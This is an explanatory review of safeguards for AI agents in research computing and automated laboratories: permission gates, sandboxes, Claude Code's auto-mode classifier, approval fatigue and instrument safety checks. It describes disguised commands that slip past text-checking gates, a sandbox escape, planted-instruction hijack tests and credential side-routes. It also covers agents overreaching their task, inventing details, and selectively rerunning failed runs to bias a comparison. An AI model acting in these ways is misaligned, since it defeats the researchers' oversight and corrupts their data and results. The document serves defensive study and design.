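The disguises include abbreviated file names, roundabout paths to a folder, and Python code that does the same thing as a blocked shell command. Five of the 122 could never have run, so Jing calculated success rates on the other 117. These five of the study's eight configurations are directly comparable.

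| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs commands directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a file check before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is a set of limits the operating system places on a program, such as where it may write files. The last two rows differ only in the sandbox, so it accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. The sandbox stops a forbidden write however the agent phrased the command, while the gate has to interpret the command first. The file check made no difference to disguised attacks, but with it the system blocked 90.3% of altered, forged and reused approvals, up from 61.3%.

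The 7.7% covers only disguised attacks. Jing also reports a "false allow" rate, which was still 23.0% with the sandbox and, judging by the percentages, appears to cover the 74 openly dangerous operations. Both rates count requests held for human approval as if they had run, on the assumption that an unattended agent might approve its own requests. A system should do better than these figures suggest if a person answers the held requests or if unanswered requests are denied.

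The sandbox also caused all the lost work, blocking 6 of the 54 legitimate tasks, while the gate blocked none. With so few tasks, the sandbox's true rate of blocking legitimate work could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The gate's rules allowed writing to the workspace and a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only to the current session's folder. Some of this loss looks avoidable if the two sets of rules agree.

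Jing calculated the last row with a model of the sandbox's behavior, then ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 attacks that gave a clear result, 5 (7.6%) took effect. The close match with the model's 7.7% is partly luck, because the model had predicted that five other attacks would take effect. Of the five that did, three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, one had its result spoiled by leftover test files, and one was a real escape that deleted a file on a different disk volume. A direct comparison gives stronger evidence for the sandbox. Switching it off changed 45 of 88 attacks from refused to executed, and none the other way.

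For comparison, Jing gave three language models the same written instruction to require approval before anything dangerous, and asked each to rule on 150 of the cases five times. They permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised attacks, counting a request for confirmation as permission, as before. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases. A gate that follows fixed rules always gives the same answer to the same case, but that answer can still be wrong.

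Testing revealed four defects that design review had missed. One was a programming error that made the gate refuse every structured request of two kinds, which looked like strictness. Another let the agent reuse approvals. The system also failed closed in only 87.5% of the fault cases. These results come from one researcher working on one Windows computer, so the percentages may not apply to a Linux cluster, though the finding that the gate and the sandbox catch different things is more likely to apply.

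### Checking a whole workflow at once

Scientific work usually consists of connected steps, and a gate that checks each step separately can miss a mismatch between them. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that loads a table of materials, trains a model to predict certain columns, and uses the model to design a new alloy. Each request can be valid on its own even if the table lacks those columns, or if the model predicts a property other than the one the design step needs.

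The proposed solution is a schema, a machine-readable description of each step's required inputs, its outputs and how the steps connect. The language model has "conversational authority", which means it can interpret the researcher's goal, ask questions and propose a plan. The schema check has execution authority, so nothing runs until the complete plan passes. If the researcher then asks for a different validation method, the system changes only that setting and checks the whole plan again. In the 24-run study, a schema that required 24 result files for the final comparison would stop the agent from averaging the 21 that remain after three runs of B fail.

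Strickland and colleagues based the design on interviews with 18 industrial researchers, who wanted computations to be repeatable but also to try alternatives quickly. Most of the team works for Intellegens, a company that sells machine-learning software for research, and all the interviewees came through the company's network. The team also had three language models score 20 existing systems for flexibility and repeatability, and none scored at the top on both. The models largely agreed, but part of the conflict between flexibility and repeatability comes from the scale itself, because its highest flexibility score requires minimal constraints on what runs.

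Other projects restrict the model in similar ways. In *ChatSpatial*, which analyses where genes are active in a tissue, the model selects from tools with pre-validated schemas instead of writing its own code. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) uses the model only to extract what the researcher wants. Ordinary software then builds the workflow, so the same reading of a request always produces the same workflow. If the model misreads the request, the workflow will be wrong.

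The main drawback is that the system can run only what somebody has already described in a schema. Writing one for a standard analysis may be worth the effort because many people may use it, but if method B is new, it has no schema. Strickland and colleagues suggest having a language model draft the missing schemas, subject to the same checks. They had not yet tested a deployed system, so it is unknown how often researchers would find that a schema was missing.

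### What a gate cannot do

A gate enforces its policy, including any mistakes in it. If the rules let the agent delete anything in the run folder, the gate will let it delete the logs from B's three failed runs. The gate also doesn't check whether an analysis is sound. *Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) points out that a workflow can run to completion and still release wrong results.

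A harmful series of steps can pass the gate if each step is permitted. Suppose an agent is comparing A and B, and the policy allows up to six repeats of failed runs. The agent repeats only B's failures, each time with a new seed, until all of them succeed. Every request is within scope and budget, yet the comparison now favours B. A gate that keeps a running total can stop a seventh repeat, but to catch the bias it would need a rule, written in advance, that requires failures of A and B to be treated alike.

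The gate fails completely if the agent has another route to the credentials, such as a command line on the researcher's cluster account. Wang acknowledges a similar weakness in ZeroGate's prototype. The program that requests uploads also holds the password for the upload service, and the service checks only that the details of the approval match, so a malicious program could invent an approval. Jing encountered the problem by accident during a test with the sandbox switched off, when two attacks reached the live system through an administrative network share and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

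Wang recommends two tests for such routes before relying on a gate. The first is to call the protected service directly with the agent's actual credentials, and the second is to check whether anything still gets through when the gate is down. On the cluster, the first test would mean logging in as the agent and trying to start run 17 without a permit.

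## Approval by people and by automated reviewers

When the gate holds run 17, a reviewer must approve or reject it. This protects the study only if the reviewer approves harmful requests less often than harmless ones. A reviewer who approves everything provides no more protection than having no gate.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode that asks the user before most commands that could change something. In its auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews them instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.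 The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier let through, while the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and the other 110 would still have got through.

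Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Still, the drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing many harmless ones.

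Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting. The testers may have been less careful than usual because a bad command couldn't damage their own projects, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands were blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These problems probably can't explain a gap as wide as 13.6% against 89%, but a researcher with years of data at risk might do considerably better than the testers.

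Evidence from ordinary use also points to fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but 62% of users have switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about a shell command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the 47.7% may be too high.

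Even a careful reader can miss the danger in some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### How the automated reviewer decides

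Anthropic's documentation gives a fixed order for deciding on each action in auto mode, with some exceptions for sensitive files and tools:

1. The user's own rules to allow, ask or deny come first. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder go ahead without review.
3. Almost everything else, including most shell commands and network access, goes to the classifier.

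In the weekend comparison of methods A and B, step 2 would let the agent edit the analysis code without review, although one edit could alter all 24 results. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's earlier account of the design, justifies this on the grounds that version control keeps such edits reviewable, but that helps only if someone reviews them.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from lookups such as file searches. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to argue that the user had implicitly approved. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, because they could contain planted instructions. But this means it can't check where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't tell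 whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

The classifier originally had two stages. The first gave a fast yes or no and leaned towards blocking, and the second reasoned through whatever the first had flagged. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

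Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous. At the testers' rate, people would approve about nine of the ten. The classifier would approve about one, and at the earlier false-alarm rate it would also block about 40 harmless requests.

Several of the default blocks would be useful on a shared cluster. The classifier should stop an agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, deleting files in a shared scratch folder by pattern instead of by name, or running a cluster command that would affect other users' jobs. The agent may delete the specific jobs it created earlier in the session.

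Anthropic's configuration guide divides the blocks into soft and hard denials. A user can lift a soft denial by naming the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting a project's shared history, but an explicit request to overwrite it does, normally for that one action. A hard denial, such as the built-in one on sending private data outside, holds whatever the user says in the conversation. The user can proceed only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

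The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit can disappear when the software shortens a long session, as Yue's instruction about her inbox did. The documentation recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must hold.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for manual approval. If no one is available during an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of the task. The fallback would therefore stop a blocked deletion on a Saturday night without bringing in the researcher. If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

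### Real sessions and deliberate attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

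These are shares of flagged sessions, so neither measures the risk in an ordinary session. The comparison also depends on flagging working the same way in both modes. If more auto mode sessions were flagged for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm would fall without any session becoming safer. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have kept manual approval for that reason. The field data agree with the experiment but would be weak evidence alone.

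Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by placing synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. There, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's usual mistakes, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

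In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks switched off, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models rather than the classifier.

### Independent tests

No outside group seems to have repeated the tester experiment, but several have tested parts of the argument, with less favorable results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target or scale of the action wasn't. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 36.8% of all changes were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Even among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the rest.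 The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic reported strengthening the classifier, and the tasks were ambiguous by design. But a request like "Clean up the run folder" is similarly ambiguous, so the 89% may not apply to a research group's own requests.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on two benchmarks of coding tasks that could have a harmful outcome. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks on the first benchmark and 62.7% on the second, compared with 19.7% and 71.6% for an agent with no approval step. The second benchmark hides the harm inside a program started by a command the agent runs, where a reviewer of the command can't see it. Wu and colleagues used another company's model as the reviewer, so they tested auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic's customers use.

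Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he notes that it still missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any version of automated review could stop a harmless-looking command from installing a malicious package. He would rather limit the data and tools the agent can reach, and Jing's results with the operating-system sandbox support this.

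Referring difficult cases to a person doesn't necessarily stop an agent from overreaching. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For a second group, a model approved some of the actions and sent the rest to the user. It sent all seven overreaching actions, but users approved 46% of those requests. Even with perfect detection, the second group showed no visible gain in blocking over the first.

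Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because they read plain descriptions, answered at most 18 requests and saw an overreaching action every few minutes at most. Some of their approvals may also have been sensible. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but a traveller might welcome.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires a little with every request. Beyond some point, sending more actions for review lets more harm through, because the reviewer has stopped paying attention by the time a harmful action arrives. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment on people, but the testers' fall from 17% to 5% makes it plausible that reviewers tire this way.

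### Fewer, larger approvals

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. If a user had an independent 3% chance of rejecting each of 16 steps, the chance of rejecting at least one would be 39%. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary part of drafting it, since choosing "no" in Claude Code means continuing to plan.

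A better reason to prefer plans is that they usually give the approver more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that the most common prompt, a raw command on one line, carries the least information. A plan can show that the agent intends to run method B with settings that method A won't get, which no single job request would reveal.

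A plan protects the user only if the agent then follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. After approving a plan in Claude Code, the user can let auto mode's classifier review the remaining actions. The classifier checks them for danger and for signs that they exceed the request, but it doesn't require each action to match the plan, as a gate with exact permits would.

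In the weekend study, the researcher could approve all 24 runs at once on Friday, along with a plan for handling failures. Deleting files or editing the analysis code would need separate approval. This would replace 24 nearly identical prompts with a few different ones, each worth reading. The same approach can work for a series of laboratory experiments.

Broad rules set in advance are less promising. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When later asked about overreaching actions, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% among people who decided on everything from the start. Yan recruited some of this group later, so assignment wasn't fully random, and the reason for the higher approval rate is unclear.

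Approvals can also come partway through a long task. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants preferred this to checking only at the end. Their preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes, but a check at the end comes too late to prevent a deletion made during the task.

Salerno and colleagues suggest two further changes. Software shouldn't turn repeated approvals into a standing rule, because the user may have been tired when giving them. It should also let the user reject a general approach, in addition to a single action. If the user refuses one command to delete old models, the agent might try another command with the same effect. The instruction "Don't free up space by deleting anything" would rule out both commands.

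### What an approver should see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how the content of a request changes the approval decision. In one example, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

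Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them violations, using one of four displays. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, and the third added the user's original restriction and a full log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the overall effect in one statement, with links to the events behind it.

| Display | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
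|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, arranged by effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether arranging that information helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was a 7.9-percentage-point gain, but the data are compatible with anything from a 3.8-point loss to a 19.7-point gain. Even with the best display, people approved about one in four violations and took twice as long as with the short description. Violations are also far rarer among real requests, so people would probably find it harder to stay attentive.

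The statement of effect has to come from a source other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues used a separate monitor that records the agent's actions and tracks which files it used to make others. The monitor caught 89.2% of violations in a dedicated test, and when it misses one, the approver sees no sign of it.

Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, runs shell commands before anyone approves them. It takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network off, and reports what changed to an AI approver. If the approver rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. This helps with commands like `make clean`, which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on instructions in a separate file.

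Wu and colleagues paired each task in their second benchmark with a safe twin that used the same command but a harmless program. An approver that read the whole conversation but saw no effects allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it saw the observed effects, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. Showing it effects predicted by a model also reduced harm, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

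A trial run on a copy of the run folder would list the files that the agent's cleanup script deletes, including a colleague's models. This wouldn't suit the training jobs, because a trial run of a ten-hour job takes ten hours. A snapshot also can't undo anything that has already left the workspace, so Caper keeps the network off.

An approver also needs to know what else the agent could do. If storage is full, the agent might be able to delete the old models, compress them, move them to slower storage or delay run 17. A prompt that offers only "delete" or "don't delete" hides the less drastic options and makes refusal look like stopping the study. None of these experiments tested whether listing alternatives improves decisions, so this advice is based on reasoning.

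More detail doesn't always help reviewers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when the display listed every step the agent had taken. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but often missed faults when the tests passed. They remained confident even after running their own checks, which were too general to reveal the faults. A researcher could open the results file, see sensible averages for methods A and B, and approve the comparison without noticing that three runs of B are missing. A line reading "21 of 24 planned runs finished; all three failures were method B" would be harder to overlook.

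### When the approver relays the agent's advice

Suppose the agent asks to delete some old models, and the researcher asks it whether anyone still needs them. The agent says no, and the researcher clicks "approve". The record now contains a human decision, but the only evidence behind it is the agent's own statement. If the agent has wrongly concluded that nobody uses the models, it will repeat the mistake in its answer, and the researcher will approve what the agent would have done alone. The approval then delays the deletion and puts a person's name on it without checking whether anyone needs the models.

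Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, describe this risk in general terms: the system that acted may also write the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify its action. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that only four made clear whether the validator was independent of the agent. They chose detailed documents, but some systems may still have independent checks that their developers haven't described.

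Anthropic found a similar effect in its automated reviewer, a classifier. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and tool results, it did worse on cases where the agent had exceeded its authority. The company thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent fewer ways to influence the decision.

A human approver can use the agent's explanation to decide what to check, then check it against another source. For the old models, the approver could look up who owns the folder and ask them. If the researcher can't tell whether a running job still reads the files, the decision should go to the cluster's administrator, who can.

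## Gates on laboratory instruments

A bad approval can be harder to undo in a laboratory than on a computing cluster. On a cluster, it may waste machine time or lose files, which a backup can often restore, but nobody can unmix two chemicals that have reacted.

Some laboratories now let software choose experiments as well as run them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes such a self-driving laboratory as a cycle in which the software represents what is known, selects the next experiment, translates it into a protocol, runs the protocol on automated equipment and analyses the data to inform the next choice. A wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard, so it can do more harm here than a false sentence from a language model.

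*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for these laboratories, lists several kinds of incidents but does not report how common they are. Reactions under AI-recommended conditions gave off more heat than the cooling could remove. Robots collided because the software's model of the space was incomplete, and misidentified materials led to incompatible combinations. According to the survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), the risk depends on the agent's authority, whether its actions can be reversed, which substances and equipment it can affect, and what a mistake would cause. An agent that only measures finished samples is therefore less risky than one that mixes them.

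Suppose an agent asks a pump to add 5 mL of hydrochloric acid to a flask. A gate could ask three questions:

- **Is the command valid?** The pump has to exist and accept a volume of 5 mL.
- **Is it physically safe?** The flask needs enough room, and nothing should be in the way of moving parts.
- **Is the experiment sensible or hazardous?** The flask might contain bleach, which releases chlorine gas when mixed with the acid. Or the addition might be harmless but tell the researcher nothing.

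Existing gates answer the question about validity much better than the one about the experiment.

### One approval for a whole campaign

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) describe a gate on a real instrument in unusual detail. At the University of Toronto, they let an agent run a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a sample into its components and measures the masses of their molecules. They wanted to find which oxidant best turns p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into a dye.

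The agent proposed the set of reactions and chemists reviewed it. People then pipetted the chemicals by hand into 28 wells of a plate: six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. The agent took over only once the plate was in the instrument. Each measurement draws 0.2 microlitres from a well, so a mistaken one would waste little besides instrument time.

Before the campaign, the agent drafts its own limits from the researcher's instructions. They cover the objective, the scoring method, the instrument method, the injection volume, the allowed wells and the maximum number of injections. The researcher approves or denies them on a card. After one approval, the agent picks each measurement without asking again. The researcher can withdraw the agent's power to act at any time with a separate switch.

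This resembles approving all 24 training runs on Friday, except that those runs are fixed in advance. The Toronto researcher approves a range of possible measurements without knowing which ones the agent will choose.

Every request to measure a well then goes through four layers of checks:

1. **Agent process.** Software around the model checks the details of the request, the emergency stop, the execution switch, the campaign limits and the method.
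2. **Backend.** The laboratory's record system confirms that the sample exists and that the request stays within the user's projects, then opens a measurement record.
3. **Device service.** A program on the instrument's own computer reserves the instrument and checks the list of approved methods, the queue and the instrument's state.
4. **Submission check.** The software looks at the instrument's status straight after submission to see whether the launch failed. The instrument's own safety interlocks stay in force throughout.

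The layers overlap only partly. The agent process and the device service both check the method, but as Liu and colleagues describe it, only the agent process checks the campaign's wells and budget. If that check had a bug, the later layers probably wouldn't stop an extra injection.

### What the checks refused

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

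| Reason | Requests | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher had not enabled execution | 1 | Agent process |
| Campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process |
| Agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent process |
| Well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Device service |
| Instrument's queue was full | 1 | Device service |

A gate enforced authority most clearly in the one refusal that came before the researcher had enabled execution. The agent then posted its request in the project's chat room for the researcher to review. The two attempts to start an existing campaign would have created a second set of limits for the same experiment. The other nine refusals prevented duplicates and clashes over the instrument.

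None of the 12 involved a forbidden well, an unapproved method or an exhausted budget, so the campaign didn't test whether the gate would enforce the main limits on the approval card.

The software must have refused a much larger share of measurement requests than 12 in 465, because the 465 calls include reading records and analysing data. Ten of the refusals came while the agent was submitting wells, and it submitted only 31 injections in all.

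The agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, so the checks had little or nothing to refuse while the agent worked alone. This is mildly reassuring about the agent, but it is weak evidence of how the gate would have performed if something had gone wrong.

Working within its limits, the agent obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and flagged the other two as possible failed sample transfers. A separate analysis of the same data confirmed the agent's finding that potassium permanganate produced far more dye than any other oxidant.

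### A limit that changed outside the approval step

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record. From then on, the gate enforced a limit that had not gone through the approval step.

The researcher was entitled to make this change, and the campaign used only 20 injections anyway. But if editing the record is enough to change the limit, the gate can't distinguish a researcher's decision from a typing error or an unauthorised edit. The design doesn't let the agent change its own limits, although that protection depends on controlling who, or what, can write to the record.

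Researchers often change their minds during an experiment, so a gate that can't accommodate this will encourage people to bypass it. An amendment step could show the old and new limits, require approval again and keep both versions. If the approval included a hash of the limits, like the hash in a permit, the software could also detect a direct edit to the limits and stop.

The budget also limited only the campaign, not the agent's total use of the instrument. With the execution switch on, the agent could submit single injections outside any campaign, and these did not count towards the limit. It made 11 of its 31 injections this way before the researcher approved the campaign.

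A researcher who approves a generous measurement budget may also be encouraging a less selective search. Because the real campaign covered every well, Liu and colleagues tested the agent's choices separately by replaying the stored data in 23 simulated campaigns. With tight budgets, the agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. With a budget of 28, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at its 21st injection. There was only one run at that budget, so this could be chance.

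Nobody used the emergency stop during the physical campaign. It is designed to refuse new submissions and keep the agent from resuming until a person releases it, but it doesn't interrupt an injection that is already running. That hardly matters for a seven-minute measurement, but if the same design controlled a reactor, a dangerous heating step could continue after someone pressed stop. Some processes are too fast for a person to stop. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash heating, which can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Protection for such equipment has to be automatic or part of its physical design.

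### Checking new code for an ion trap

The Toronto agent chose among types of measurement that people had already defined. An agent at Duke University instead writes new control code for an ion trap, which holds charged atoms in place with electric fields. The code sets voltages, frequencies and pulses, and a wrong value could damage the apparatus. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter between this agent and the hardware.

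Each call needs a token tied to its exact contents. To issue one automatically, the filter scans the agent's script for banned constructs, such as commands that start other programs on the host computer. It then runs the script in a simulator, which lists every operation the hardware would perform. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude and voltage with limits the operator set for that device.

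A value outside the limits blocks the script. A device with no set limits also blocks it until the operator sets them or approves the call by hand. The same happens if the simulator is unavailable.

Like Caper's trial runs of shell commands, the simulation can reveal effects that are hard to see in the code. For example, if a script raises a voltage slightly on each pass through a loop, the simulator's list would show the final voltage.

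However, the simulator follows only one path through the code. Its simulated light detector always reports zero photons, so if a script raises a trap voltage only when the detector detects light, the simulator never reaches that instruction. The filter is meant to reject scripts that make such decisions, but it can miss the same logic written in a different form. This wasn't a practical problem for the calibration work at Duke, because those scripts fixed every hardware operation before taking any measurement.

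The filter also stores its approval of each script so that an identical copy can skip the simulation. These approvals don't expire, so if the operator tightens a voltage limit, an old script can still run under the looser one until the operator cancels its approval by hand. As in Toronto, the limit in force can differ from the one a person approved.

Wang, Qi and colleagues do not let the agent operate the most hazardous equipment. The filter's settings forbid any use of a device that releases oxygen gas, so a script that tries to operate it fails the review. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap has a separate power supply, and the agent has no connection to it. The oven is better protected than the oxygen device because its safety doesn't depend on the filter working correctly.

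These restrictions left the agent enough freedom to build a full set of calibration routines from a few general instructions. But the filter only protects hardware, and whether an experiment is sensible is explicitly outside its scope.

### Reviewed commands and written safety rules

Another approach stops the agent from writing control code during an experiment. In *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a software layer for self-driving laboratories, engineers write and review a driver for each instrument. The agent can use only the driver's listed commands, such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume. PUDA checks that each command exists and that its inputs are complete, of the right type and within the allowed range. An agent can help improve a driver between experiments, but the new version needs review before use.

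People can review a short list of commands more thoroughly than a stream of new scripts. As with workflow schemas, the agent can do only what somebody has already defined, which would rule out much of the work at Duke. Ren and colleagues state that PUDA doesn't certify chemical safety or guarantee that every command is safe. They describe deployments in several laboratories but don't measure how many errors the checks prevent.

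A series of valid commands can still cause an accident. If a pump accepts volumes up to 20 mL, three additions of 20 mL will all pass a range check, but the third will overflow a 50 mL flask. To prevent this, the gate has to track what is in the flask.

*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) used a real robot arm that prepares solutions to test a gate that tracks the state of the laboratory. The gate checks whether each request is well formed, fits the current stage of the procedure and is physically feasible. For example, it prevents the arm from picking up the pH meter while holding a test tube.

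In one task, the agent had to bring a solution to pH 5. The table shows how many actions the gate blocked with and without lessons stored from earlier experiments.

| Model | Blocked, no stored lessons | Blocked, with stored lessons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 |

All six attempts succeeded. The average number of blocked actions fell from 6 to 0.67, but one model accounted for nearly all of the drop, and the table has only one result for each combination. Fewer blocked actions suggest the agent was making better proposals, but they don't show how reliable the gate was, because the counts exclude any unsafe actions it let through.

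People wrote the safety rules for that robot. Laboratories already have many such rules in manuals and operating procedures, but a robot's controller can't apply a sentence directly. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, trained a language model to translate written rules into automatic checks. One rule for hydrochloric acid reads "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations"; sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient in bleach. The translation has six parts:

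- **type of rule:** chemical incompatibility
- **substances:** hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
- **actions covered:** pour, transfer and mix
- **condition:** the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance
- **severity:** high
- **response:** block the action

Before each robot movement, the software checks the proposed action against the recorded contents of the containers. It would stop the robot from adding acid to a flask of bleach, as long as the flask's contents were recorded correctly.

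In a simulated laboratory, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8% with LabGuard's full translator, 34.2% with a simple translator that matched patterns in the text, and 39.5% with the untuned model on which the full translator was based. The full translator therefore improved on the simple one by about 10 percentage points. All three rates come from robots with translated checks, so they don't show how much safer the robots were than they would have been with no checks.

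For rules from sources that were not in its training data, the full translator reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time. Some of the other conditions may still have worked, since two differently written conditions can have the same effect. But a laboratory should have someone read each translated rule before a robot uses it. The benchmark was built from 203 original rules, few enough for a person to check.

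### Keeping a reaction within limits

A check before each command may not be enough for a chemical reaction, which can keep heating up after the command has finished. *Safe-SDL* proposes operating limits on the state of the whole laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, robot positions and contact between materials. A controller continuously adjusts the agent's commands to keep the laboratory within these limits.

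The controller uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from a limit. For a reactor with a maximum temperature of T_max, a simple choice is h = T_max − T, where T is the current temperature. The reactor is within its limit as long as h is at least zero. The controller also restricts how fast h can shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −γh, which means dT/dt ≤ γ(T_max − T)

The constant γ sets how quickly the system may approach its safety limit. Suppose the maximum temperature is 100 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 60 °C the temperature may rise by at most 4 °C per minute, at 90 °C by 1 °C per minute, and at 100 °C not at all. If the agent requests faster heating, the controller issues the permitted command closest to the request.

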